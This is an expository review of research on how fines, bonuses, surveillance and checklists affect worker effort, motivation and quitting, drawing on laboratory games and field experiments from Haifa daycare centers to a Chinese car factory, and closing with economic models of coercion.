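Between the first session and the third, interest, measured in seconds, fell by about 50 among the paid students and rose by 28 among the unpaid students. With 12 students in each group, that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Praise did not reduce interest when Deci used it instead of money.

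Many similar experiments followed, and psychologists disagreed about what they showed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) pooled about a hundred of them and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found harm only when people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, however well they did it. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) objected that this analysis had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. In their own analysis of 128 experiments, praise increased the time people later chose to spend on a task by 0.33 standard deviations. Tangible rewards reduced it by 0.40 if they were for taking part, 0.36 if they were for finishing and 0.28 if they were for doing well.

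Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 with an analysis that separated dull tasks from enjoyable ones. Rewards increased interest in dull tasks, but reduced interest in enjoyable ones when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance. By then the two sides disagreed more about how much the results mattered than about the results themselves.

Deci's results may not matter much to an employer, because he measured interest after the payments had stopped, and most employers go on paying. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) looked at performance instead, in studies covering forty years and more than 200,000 people. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they had incentives, though the link was weaker when pay depended directly on performance. Incentives predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation was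 the better predictor of quality. Many of these studies only compared people who already differed in motivation, so they can't show how paying a particular person would affect that person's work.

Fehr and Falk (2002), in *Psychological Foundations of Incentives*, called the psychologists' results intriguing but thought nobody had yet shown their economic relevance. Researchers in Sweden reported in 2023 that paying people about $24 to get a Covid vaccination did not make them less likely to get later doses, though this large trial concerned health and not work.

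### Small payments and a small fine

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that a payment could reduce performance even while it was still on offer. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. All received 60 shekels for coming, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
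|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, pairs of high school students went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, pairs promised 1 percent of their takings collected 154, and pairs promised 10 percent collected 219. The commission came from the researchers, not from the charity's takings. Even the larger commission did not improve on no payment, although students taking the test had done better with a decent payment than with none. The fundraisers had a good cause to work for, and a commission could displace that motive. It is less obvious what motivated the unpaid students to answer test questions.

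The same two economists tested a fine in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Some parents at ten daycare centers in Haifa collected their children late, which kept a teacher waiting. Six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centers roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centers without a fine.

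Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations. Parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher and started seeing it as a service with a low price. Or they may have been unsure how the center would respond to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst response was mild. Either would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

The parents in this study were customers, although economists often cite it as evidence about workers. They could not lose a job or a promotion by being late, and the teacher they kept waiting was the employee. The study also tested only one small fine. A fine of 200 shekels would probably have made most parents punctual. The test took place in ten centers, and because parents at the same center can copy each other, the number of centers is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of families.

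### Threatening a fine and choosing not to

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, studied fines that one person could threaten to impose on another. Their game had no wage or job, but its first player set terms as an employer does, and its second decided how much to give back, as a worker does. Both began with 10 units of money. The employer sent the worker an amount *x* of up to 10 units, which the experimenters tripled, and named the return he wanted. The worker then sent back any amount *y* from zero to 3*x*. They ended with:

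- employer: 10 − *x* + *y*
- worker: 10 + 3*x* − *y*

In one version, the employer could also announce in advance a fine of 4 units if the worker returned less than the employer had asked for. The employer did not receive the fine. A selfish worker would return nothing without this threat and never more than 4 units with it. The players were students at the University of Bonn, who played once and anonymously.

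| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the employer sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Amount the worker returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Employer's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |

Workers returned twice as much to employers who had given up the threat as to employers who had made it, partly because those who gave it up had sent more. But their workers also returned a larger share, and when Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts employers had sent and requested, the threat still lowered the return by about 4.6 units.

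Employers chose whether to threaten a fine, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. It is safer to compare all 45 pairs that had a fine available with the 24 pairs that did not. With a fine available, the average return works out at about 8.2 units and employers' average earnings at 10.7, compared with 7.8 and 11.3 without one. So having the option made little difference to employers as a group. Those who threatened a fine did worse than employers without the option, while those who declined to threaten did better. The benefit of declining may also depend on how rare it is, since leaving out a threat would not look especially trusting if nobody made threats.

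The amount the employer asked for also mattered. The two players end up equal when the worker returns 2*x*, or two-thirds of the tripled amount. When employers asked for that much or less, the threat lowered the share returned from 43 to 35 percent, a drop that could be chance. When they asked for more, workers returned 60 percent without the threat but 22 percent under it, with nearly half returning nothing. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that workers were reacting mainly to threats used to back greedy demands. But the 60 percent figure is very weak evidence, because the overall averages imply that only about four employers made a high demand without a threat.

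Two-thirds of the employers threatened the fine even though it seemed to cost them money. To test whether they had misjudged how workers would respond, Fehr and Rockenbach ran the game with 50 new pairs and showed the employers charts of how earlier workers had responded. About two-thirds still made the threat. The researchers inferred that people want to punish cheats even when they lose money by it. Alternatively, the employers may have reasonably suspected that the difference in the charts came from the kind of employer who makes threats, not from the threat itself.

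### Chief executives

People who run companies might use penalties more skillfully than students do. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) ran almost the same game with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 126 students at the University of Costa Rica. The stakes were ten times higher for the executives, who earned an average of $65 each. Everyone played once with a fine available and once without, each time with a new partner. The table shows the share of the tripled amount that workers returned.

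| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 44% | 33% | 61% |
| Students | 32% | 35% | 53% |

Executives sent more money than students and returned more of what they received. They threatened a fine in 61 percent of cases, and students did so in 79 percent. Executives who threatened a fine earned 10.0 units on average, compared with 16.5 for those who chose not to.

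Students who faced a threat returned less than students whose employer had declined to make one, but about as much as students in the game without fines. Executives who faced a threat returned less than executives in the game without fines, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Fehr and List describe threats as backfiring in both groups, but the evidence is stronger that both groups returned more when the employer could have threatened a fine and did not, which they call the hidden return of an incentive. As in Bonn, the two effects roughly canceled out, and executives returned 44 percent overall whether or not a fine was available.

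### A bonus that nobody can enforce

An employer who gives up fines still needs some way of rewarding good work. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, which *Econometrica* published in 2007, let employers choose among different contracts. Workers chose an effort from 1 to 10, and each unit earned the employer 10 points. The cost to the worker rose as follows:

| Effort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
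|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |

Employers could offer up to three contracts:

- **Trust contract:** The employer pays a fixed wage and asks for a certain effort.
- **Incentive contract:** The employer pays a wage, spends 10 points on checks and fines a worker caught giving less than the effort requested. The checks catch one shirker in three, and the fine cannot exceed 13.
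- **Bonus contract:** The employer pays a wage and promises a bonus for good work, but decides whether to pay it only after seeing the effort.

The largest fine costs a shirker 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3 points, on average. That makes an effort of 4, which costs 4 points, worthwhile, but not an effort of 5, which costs 6. With selfish workers, an employer using the incentive contract therefore does best by asking for an effort of 4 and paying a wage of 4, which earns the employer 40 − 4 − 10, or 26 points. Under either of the other contracts, a selfish worker chooses an effort of 1, and the employer earns at most 10 points.

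Students in Munich played ten rounds, with a new partner each time. In some sessions the bonus contract was not available.

| | Share of offers, no bonus contract available | Employer's average profit | Share of offers, all three available | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31% | −2.4 | 0% | – |
| Incentive | 69% | −0.9 | 12% | −9 |
| Bonus | – | – | 88% | 27 |

The trust contract failed because workers repaid generosity too little. In the sessions without bonuses, an extra 10 points of wage raised effort by only 0.4, which was worth 4 points to the employer. The incentive contract did badly because employers often asked for more effort than the fine could enforce. They did this in 79 of the 135 incentive contracts offered in those sessions. Of the workers who accepted such a contract, 62 percent gave the minimum effort, and employers lost an average of 7.6 points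 per contract. When employers asked for an effort they could enforce, only about a quarter of workers shirked, and the average profit was 8.6 points. Many employers learned to do this over the ten rounds, but even these enforceable contracts earned them less than a third of what the bonus contract did.

Under the bonus contract, average effort was above 5 in most rounds, compared with 2 to 3 under the incentive contract. Employers generally paid no bonus for an effort of 1 or 2 and close to 30 points for the highest efforts. Each extra unit of effort raised the bonus by 2.86 points on average. Each step up to 7 cost the worker 2 points or less, and the step to 8 cost 3, so even a selfish worker did best by choosing 7. In a fifth of the cases where a worker gave more than the minimum effort, the employer broke their word and paid no bonus.

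Fehr and colleagues explain the difference between the trust and bonus contracts with a model in which 60 percent of people are selfish and 40 percent want to share the gains equally, a proportion they took from earlier experiments. Write *c*′ for the cost of one more unit of effort. Under the trust contract, a fair worker chooses the effort that makes both sides' earnings equal:

10*e* − *w* = *w* − *c*(*e*)

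One extra wage point then raises this worker's effort by 2/(10 + *c*′), which is at most 2/11. Only 40 percent of workers respond this way, so average effort rises by about 0.07, and the employer gets back 0.7 points for each point spent.

Under the bonus contract, a fair employer equalizes earnings instead:

10*e* − *w* − *b* = *w* + *b* − *c*(*e*)

Each extra unit of effort raises this employer's bonus *b* by (10 + *c*′)/2. The worker has a 40 percent chance of meeting such an employer, so a selfish worker gains from more effort as long as

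0.4 × (10 + *c*′)/2 > *c*′

When the next unit of effort costs 2, the left side is 2.4 and the worker adds that unit. When it costs 3, the left side is 2.6 and the worker stops at an effort of 7. The model predicts a base wage of 15 and an average effort of 5, both close to the observed values.

A generous wage can motivate only fair workers, but an unenforceable bonus can also motivate selfish ones if they think the employer might pay it. The bonus also puts less at risk, because the worker goes first and could lose 10 points of effort, whereas an employer who pays a generous wage first could lose all of it. Selfish employers benefit as well, since workers cannot tell them from the fair ones. The bonus works only while enough employers pay it, because workers who had learned that promises at their firm meant nothing would have no reason to try.

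The participants might have been copying real life, where firms keep their promises to protect their reputations. Fehr and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with buyers and sellers. The buyer now promised the bonus, although in real life the seller usually has the reputation to protect. Buyers still chose the bonus contract 85 percent of the time and earned 22 points from it, compared with 1 from the incentive contract.

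Bonuses of this kind have another advantage when the employer can measure only part of the work. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt gave workers two tasks, but a contract could cover only one of them. Almost all workers on a piece rate concentrated on that task and neglected the other. Workers who hoped for a voluntary bonus put high effort into both.

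### When a fine raises effort

In *Do Incentive Contracts Undermine Voluntary Cooperation?* (2002), Fehr and Gächter found that contracts with incentives produced a smaller total gain than contracts without incentives, because workers stopped giving anything extra. Employers still preferred the incentive contracts, since they kept a much larger share of the smaller total.

Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, studied the same question with 500 students in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Effort ran from 1 to 20, and each unit earned the employer 35 points and cost the worker 7. Employers could fine workers up to 80 points for missing a target or, in other sessions, promise an enforceable bonus of up to 80 points for reaching it. Unlike the Munich fine, this fine applied to every worker who missed the target, and it was large enough to enforce an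 effort of 12.

Among strangers, average effort was 3.7 under a plain wage, 7.1 with a fine and 6.9 with a bonus. The total gain also roughly doubled, contrary to the 2002 result. But when the fine could enforce the target, almost nobody gave more effort than the contract made worthwhile. About three-quarters of workers gave exactly the effort a selfish person would have chosen, and nearly all the rest gave the minimum.

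The damage appeared when the incentives ended. Workers who had started with fines or bonuses then gave an average effort of 1.8 under a plain wage, compared with 4.2 among workers who had never had incentives. Employers caused much of this difference by offering lower wages than employers who had used only plain wages. Workers who still gave more than the minimum continued to respond to good pay. Pairs who stayed together throughout gave much more effort, but those who had used incentives averaged 12.6 after the incentives ended, compared with 16.9 in pairs who had never used them.

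These sessions also cast doubt on the hidden return from not using an available threat. Among strangers, employers left out the fine or bonus in only about 26 accepted contracts, and workers gave close to the minimum effort. In lasting pairs, employers left it out about as often, and effort averaged 18.4. Workers may respond more to an employer's choice not to threaten them when they know the employer. But there were so few cases among strangers that a handful of stingy employers could have produced the low figure.

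The size of a penalty matters mainly relative to what the employer asks for. The Bonn fine could force a worker to return at most 4 units, while employers often asked for three or four times as much. The St. Gallen fine could enforce more than half of the maximum effort. Experimenters cannot test penalties as severe as physical punishment, so these results cover only mild penalties.

The effect of a penalty also depends on its purpose. In group experiments where members can pay to punish those who contribute nothing, punishment raises contributions, and Fehr and Rockenbach attribute this to the punisher acting for the group rather than for private gain. Managers seem to make a similar distinction. Fehr and Falk describe interviews in which personnel managers told the economist Truman Bewley that they used dismissal mainly to remove "bad characters and incompetents" and avoided it as a threat.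 Their staff resented colleagues who did not do their share, so a dismissal could seem fair to everyone else. Relabeling a penalty has a less reliable effect. Fehr and Gächter found in 2002 that workers tried much harder when the same incentive was presented as a bonus instead of a pay cut, but Gächter and colleagues found no consistent difference.

Daniel Houser and colleagues (2008) compared threats of a fine that employers had chosen with threats that chance had imposed, in a game much like the one in Bonn. Workers behaved the same way in both cases, which is surprising because workers in the experiments on required minimums hardly minded a restriction that came from someone other than the employer. Under threat, most workers returned nothing if the employer had asked for a lot compared with the fine, and exactly the requested amount if he had asked for little. Without a threat, workers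 typically returned something in between. The threat of a fine seems to make workers calculate whether paying it is worthwhile, even when nobody meant it as an insult.

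## Monitoring in real workplaces

In a laboratory game, a required minimum serves only to limit the worker. Real employers monitor to catch problems such as fundraising callers inventing donations, bread going stale and cars leaving the assembly line with loose bolts, so monitoring has benefits that the games leave out. Workers also have more ways to respond to monitoring than they do in the games, such as being careless where nobody checks or finding another job.

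### Fewer checks at a call center

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor, describes the best-known early field experiment on monitoring. It took place at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Callers earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company discouraged this by calling back a sample of the supposed donors. For the experiment, it varied how likely callers at some of its centers thought they were to be caught making a false report.

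When checks became rarer, callers reported more pledges that looked suspicious, as standard theory predicts. But many callers did not change their behavior. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports that the extra shirking came from employees with a less positive attitude toward the company, while those who thought well of it behaved the same with fewer checks. Treating people well might therefore save an employer some of the cost of checking. However, these attitudes were not randomly assigned, and a caller who meant to cheat may have disliked the company for trying to stop it.

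The result does not fit Frey's theory well. If checks had been crowding out honesty, callers should have become more honest as the checks eased, but on average they became less honest. However, these callers were used to checks, and goodwill that monitoring has destroyed may not return as soon as monitoring eases.

Golvine de Rochambeau's experiment with truck drivers in Liberia came closer to the laboratory results. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring raised the drivers' effort on average, but some drivers did less. Jensen and colleagues add that monitoring lowered the performance of drivers who had been doing well beforehand.

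Friebel and colleagues list five field experiments in which monitoring brought benefits, including the call-center study. Another of the five, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe's *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, tested monitoring, feedback, targets and charitable incentives on airline captains for eight months. Monitoring and targets raised productivity the most. Field evidence is therefore more favorable to monitoring than laboratory evidence, at least for the behavior the employer monitors.

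### Losses where nobody is checking

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students in Germany to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins in four boxes. The students took the coins home and chose the exact time to return them the next day, so they could do careless work, return the coins late or steal some of them.

One group earned €20 whatever they did. In the other two groups, the experimenters checked one of the four boxes. Students in the mild-penalty group lost €1 if that box contained more than 10 mistakes, while those in the harsh-penalty group lost €15 if it contained more than 2.

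| | No monitoring | Mild penalty | Harsh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Reported working time in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

Only the harsh penalty reduced mistakes. Belot and Schröder report a reduction of 40 percent, though the averages imply about a third. Even that figure is uncertain, because the number of mistakes varied far more between students than the statistical method assumed. In a simple comparison of the averages, the difference could be due to chance.

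The effect on punctuality is clearer. Both penalties raised the chance of returning late by about 35 percentage points. Extra care over the coins cannot explain this, because students under the mild penalty worked no longer and no more accurately than unmonitored students. Belot and Schröder think that students resented the distrust and retaliated by returning late. Careless work could cost them money and theft is a crime, but they lost nothing by being a few minutes late. Another possible explanation is that monitored students had to come back again later for the rest of their pay, which may have annoyed them or made the first appointment seem less important.

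A larger experiment traced the losses to particular workers and tasks. Researchers hired 693 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs, without telling them that they were in a study. Workers earned $1 for each set of 20 pictures from lacrosse matches. For each picture, they either entered five details or declared it unreadable. After a first set without checks, about half of the workers learned that they would lose their pay for the second set if they declared more than 8 pictures unreadable. The researchers deliberately made this rule easy to evade, because a strong disciplining effect could mask a hidden cost of control. Workers could call every picture readable and type in nonsense.

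Control reduced correct answers by 0.7 pictures per worker, or 5.5 percent. Controlled workers skipped 0.3 fewer readable pictures than free workers, so an employer who counted only skipped pictures would have thought the rule was working. But controlled workers also got about one more picture wrong. About 0.3 of those extra errors replaced skips, which left the number of correct answers unchanged. The other 0.7 must have been on pictures that workers would have got right if left free.

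Control reduced output by 8.7 percent among workers who had been trying, as judged by their spending longer than the median on the first set, but made no significant difference to the others. Correct answers fell by 20.5 percent on the hardest third of the pictures and barely fell on the easiest third. The percentage for hard pictures is so large partly because few people got them right to begin with. The number of correct answers lost was about the same on pictures of medium difficulty. Whether the hard ones matter more depends on the job. For example, a garage will quickly lose customers if its mechanics fix every simple fault but give up on the difficult ones.

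### How effort moves to what the employer measures

Monitored workers can shift effort away from unmeasured work even if monitoring doesn't offend them, because they have less time for it when they spend more on monitored tasks. Resentment adds to this shift, since workers can cut back on unmeasured work without penalty.

In an invented example, a nurse divides 40 hours a week between tasks that the hospital records and conversations with patients, which go unrecorded. Write *a* for her recorded hours and *b* for her unrecorded hours. Let *g* be her goodwill, which applies equally to both kinds of work, and *r* the pressure or reward attached to recorded work. She chooses the division that maximizes

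(*g* + *r*) ln *a* + *g* ln *b*

The logarithms mean that each further hour on one kind of work does less good than the hour before. Her best choice is

*b* = 40 × *g*/(2*g* + *r*)

| | Goodwill, *g* | Pressure, *r* | Recorded hours | Unrecorded hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Monitoring, goodwill unchanged | 1 | 1 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Monitoring, goodwill halved | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 10 |

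When monitoring halves the nurse's goodwill, her recorded hours rise again, so the hospital's figures improve even though she cares less about the work. The example holds her total hours fixed. A real nurse might also work less overall, but much of the damage would still not appear in the records.

Nursing homes showed an effect similar to the one in the second row. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Susan Feng Lu in which closer monitoring of some aspects of quality made the others worse. Customers chose homes by the monitored aspects, so the homes had a reason to neglect the rest that didn't depend on resentment. Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied the same problem among 126 workers in Chinese factories in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. Jensen and colleagues cite it as evidence that people favor the work they are paid for, even under a credible threat of punishment for neglecting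 other work.

Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) paraphrase a Reddit post in which a worker complains that people sacrifice quality and safety to improve their tracked times, leaving everyone to compete against less realistic expectations. One complaint is poor evidence of how often this happens, but it describes a mechanism that short experiments miss because their targets do not rise with workers' performance.

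An employer can limit this shift in effort by also checking the part of the work that employees neglect. In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013), a field experiment at a data-entry business, piece rates raised the quantity of work, and sufficient monitoring could improve its quality. This works only for aspects of the work that somebody can check, which excludes much discretionary effort.

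### When monitoring feels like attention

Jensen and colleagues found that monitoring can improve even work that the monitor does not mention. They studied 113 herders in northern Kenya whose job was to photograph grazing land with a smartphone and record what was growing there. Each submission earned 5 to 40 US cents, for up to ten a day. The employer could easily count the submissions but had trouble judging their quality from a distance.

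Supervisors phoned workers in two randomly chosen groups every five days. In one group, they told workers only how much data had arrived and how many of the photographs showed grass. In the other, they also told workers how much of the data was poor on two measures of quality. A third group received no calls. Pay and the grounds for dismissal stayed the same for everyone.

When supervisors called workers about quality, it improved, even in aspects the supervisors had not mentioned. Quality improved more than it did after calls that avoided the subject. The calls about quality had no significant effect on the work that earned money. Monitored workers became more satisfied with their jobs, which Jensen and colleagues think explains the improvement. Someone working alone in a remote area may take a call about the work as a sign that it matters to somebody. Frey and Jegen would call this crowding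 in.

Workers in this job could also easily avoid the nurse's dilemma. They had to leave an hour between paid photographs, and a careful submission took much less than an hour, so they could take more care over each one without sending in fewer. They may also have worried that they could lose the job for bad work, regardless of the rules.

### Surveillance without an explanation

Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, tested whether it matters if managers explain surveillance. They hired 434 freelancers through the website Upwork, used software to track their activity, and then sorted them into low and high performers. Within each group, they randomly varied whether surveillance continued and whether the manager said that decision was based on the worker's performance.

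On average, surveillance had no significant effect on output, but its effect depended on what managers said about it. Clark reports the size of two losses in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, an account from Lyons's university.

| Workers | Decision without an explanation | Comparison group | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | Surveillance continues | Low performers who could turn it off | About −17% |
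| High performers | Surveillance ends | High performers still under surveillance | −17% |

The loss among low performers fits most theories of control aversion, but the loss among high performers does not, because they had just gained some freedom and privacy. They may have concluded that the manager had stopped caring about the work, or they may have been unsure how to interpret the change. They did not see the end of surveillance as a reward and said they would have preferred more money.

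Lyons takes the results as evidence that workers want to understand their managers' decisions. This is plausible and agrees with the laboratory finding that control does less harm when workers can see a good reason for it. But the groups in the table also differed in whether surveillance continued, so the two figures do not measure the effect of an explanation alone. The explanations also told workers how the manager rated them, which may itself have affected their effort.

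### Two checklists in a bakery chain

Friebel and colleagues removed some monitoring, whereas most field experiments add it. They worked with a German bakery chain whose 145 stores used 22 checklists. Workers said they spent over 5 hours a week on these forms, and store managers said they spent over 8. The researchers interviewed staff about the value of each checklist and picked two that scored badly and the company was willing to drop.

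Workers had to sign the "operational checklist" every day to confirm that they had, for instance, handled the doughnuts correctly, made eye contact and smiled. The "daily protocol" recorded the cash in each register, sold-out products, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Head office rarely looked at the completed forms, but employees could lose their jobs for filling one in falsely.

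Friebel and colleagues set out the costs and benefits in a simple formula. A checklist takes time worth *c* and does further damage θ by annoying or discouraging workers. A problem that would cost *k* occurs with probability *p*, and the checklist catches it with probability *m*. Removing the checklist therefore gains the store

*c* + θ − *mpk*

Suppose the list costs the store €20 a week in time and €30 a week in lost goodwill, and that it catches half of all problems, which cost €400 each. If a problem occurs one week in ten, the list prevents an average loss of €20 a week, and the store gains €30 a week by dropping it. If a problem occurs every other week, the list prevents an average loss of €100 a week, and dropping it costs the store €50 a week. Surgeons and pilots face large values of *k*, which is probably one reason they put up with checklists. In the control games, *k* is no more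 than the small transfer that a selfish worker would have withheld.

In April 2021, the chain dropped both lists in a randomly chosen half of its stores, in an experiment that lasted ten months. Before the draw, the regional managers, who each oversaw about ten stores, had predicted which stores this would help, and they expected it to help about half of them.

| | All stores | Stores where regional managers expected a benefit | Other stores |
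|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sales | +2.7% | +5.2% | About 0 |
| Store managers who quit, lists kept | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Store managers who quit, lists removed | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The sales increase across all stores is just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07), but the evidence is much stronger for the stores that the regional managers had picked (p = 0.01). Only 14 store managers quit in total, so the exact ratio means little. The company found no increase in waste and theft combined, and undercover shoppers rated the stores as highly as before.

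Removing the lists made workers who had completed an apprenticeship about 35 percent less likely to leave in a given month, but it made untrained workers about 20 percent more likely to leave. The lists may have reassured people in their first weeks on the job, even if experienced bakers found them insulting.

Sales rose by similar amounts in busy and quiet hours, which suggests that the stores did not sell more simply because workers had more time. The two lists had taken an average worker about 70 minutes a week, and if the extra time explained the gain, sales should have risen mainly in the busy hours. Workers in stores without the lists also reported more trust between themselves and head office (by 0.28 standard deviations) and more commitment to their store (by 0.21). Only 35 percent of workers answered the survey, though removing the lists did not affect who answered.

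The chief operating officer had announced the change in a letter saying that the company trusted its staff to keep up standards without the lists. The experiment therefore tested removing control together with an explicit statement of trust. Without the letter, the effect might have been smaller or, given Kala and Lyons's results with high performers, might not have been positive at all.

The company later abolished the operational checklist in every store but brought back the daily protocol, which some workers had found useful. That decision fits the formula, since the protocol's messages to the next shift can prevent real problems. Signing the checklist to confirm a smile probably prevents very few.

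### Bonuses and monitoring in a car factory

*Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) compared pay and monitoring at a Chinese electric car factory where about a quarter of new workers left within ten days.

In the pay experiment, the company offered jobs to 328 applicants and promised a random third of them a signing bonus of 1,600 yuan, nearly half a month's pay. About half of the others who were still there after a month received a surprise bonus of the same size. In the monitoring experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of 79 workstations for one extra inspection a week over six weeks. The inspector rated each worker on a form while the workers were present. The table gives the main estimates from *Money or Monitoring*.

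| | Signing bonus | Surprise bonus | Extra monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per month | +16 to 21 | +30 to 33 | No clear change |
| Team manager's rating (out of 100) | No clear change | No clear change | +3.1, from about 81 |
| Likelihood of staying to the end of the year | +18.7% | +55.1% | −12.5% |

Bonuses led people to work more hours, which Cai and colleagues suggest was a form of gift exchange, but did not improve the work itself. Monitoring did improve the work, mostly in quality and safety, but did not increase hours.

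Workers who received a bonus had a financial reason to stay. They had to repay the 1,600 yuan if they left before the end of December 2023, which was also when the researchers counted who was still there. Some may have stayed out of gratitude, but a selfish worker would also have had good reason to wait until January. The surprise bonus looks more effective partly because it went only to workers who had already stayed through the first month, when most of those who disliked the job left.

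The added monitoring was surprisingly light for its effect. Each station already received about 11 inspections a week, and the experiment added less than one on average, because inspectors did not make every planned visit. Yet more workers began leaving the monitored stations within about a week. The number of visits probably mattered less than having to stand at a machine while an inspector wrote down a grade. These workers already had plenty of attention, whereas for the Kenyan herders a phone call was almost the only sign of interest from their employer.

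Workers can also monitor their managers. In *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations*, Cai and Wang (2023) had workers at a car manufacturer in China rate their managers every month. The experiment covered 76 production teams with 1,250 workers, according to J-PAL's *Worker Evaluations of Managers and Productivity in China*. Teams that rated their managers became more productive without closer monitoring of the workers. Fewer of their members left, and workers reported being happier. Cai and Wang's evidence suggests that managers learned from the ratings and changed how they behaved.

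### Electronic monitoring and stress

Software can now record keystrokes, screens, locations and idle minutes at almost no cost. Psychologists have studied the effects of such monitoring in far more workplaces than economists have. Siegel and colleagues (2022), Ravid and colleagues (2023) and König (2025) each combined such studies in a meta-analysis. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's summary of the three, electronic monitoring did not consistently improve performance but was associated with more stress.

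Monitoring can change performance in particular settings even if it brings no consistent gain across them. An average of the results from the call center and the lacrosse pictures, for example, would describe neither. Other reviews that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite found better performance where monitoring came with feedback and had consequences for the worker, and worse performance where the task was difficult or the monitoring intense. The results for the difficult lacrosse pictures and the phone calls in Kenya fit this pattern.

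Much of this research only compares monitored workers with other workers, using questionnaires. Companies may install tracking software where work is already going badly, which would make it look less effective than it is. They may also install it in jobs that were already stressful. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling add that few studies follow workers over a long period or use well-tested questionnaires. The link with stress is still worth taking seriously, because stress harms workers even if their output stays the same, and an employer who measures only output won't notice it.

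### Workers who leave

Quitting affects both the employer's costs and a study's results. If monitoring drives out the most resentful workers, those who remain will seem more tolerant of it than the original workforce was. Average performance will also rise if the least able workers leave, even if nobody improves. At the car factory, Cai and colleagues found that the workers who left differed little from those who stayed, so the better ratings probably reflected better work.

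The company lost money on the extra monitoring all the same, because it had to recruit and train replacements. Write *v* for the value of the improvement in each worker's performance, *d* for the additional share of workers who quit, and *R* for the cost of replacing one. Monitoring pays, apart from the inspectors' wages, only if

*v* > *dR*

Suppose monitoring causes one extra worker in eight to leave, and replacing each one costs a month's pay, about 3,400 yuan at this factory. To be worthwhile, monitoring must raise the value of the average employee's work by more than 425 yuan. A study that measured only performance would have missed this cost and recommended the inspections.

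Quitting also gives the employer information. Workers who would never complain to a manager can still leave, and a company that keeps replacing them has a reason to find out why. The bakery chain agreed to look at its checklists partly because its head of personnel was worried about losing trained staff.

Coerced workers cannot send this signal. If nobody can leave, *d* is zero whatever people think of the monitoring, and under the formula the employer should monitor whenever *v* is greater than zero. The inspections that lost money at the car factory would then look profitable, even if the workers hated them just as much. Their resentment could still lower the quality of work that nobody checks. A low quit rate there would not show that they accepted how their employer treated them.

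## How coercion changes the problem of getting effort

An employer who can stop workers from leaving does not have to make the job worth keeping. Dismissal is no threat to someone who would be glad to leave, but the employer can use pain, confinement and threats against anyone who escapes. Economists have modeled how these methods affect a selfish worker's effort. Their models leave out goodwill, so predicting hidden costs means asking what each explanation of control aversion requires and whether it still applies to a person who cannot refuse.

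### Pain as an incentive

*Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) uses a model to show that threatening pain can be rational, and that employers inflict it on people whose alternatives are bad. The employer in the model can see whether the work succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so to motivate effort, success must leave the worker better off than failure. The employer can create this gap by paying for success, inflicting pain after failure, or both. But workers who can refuse will accept the risk of pain only if the job as a whole is at least as good as their alternative.

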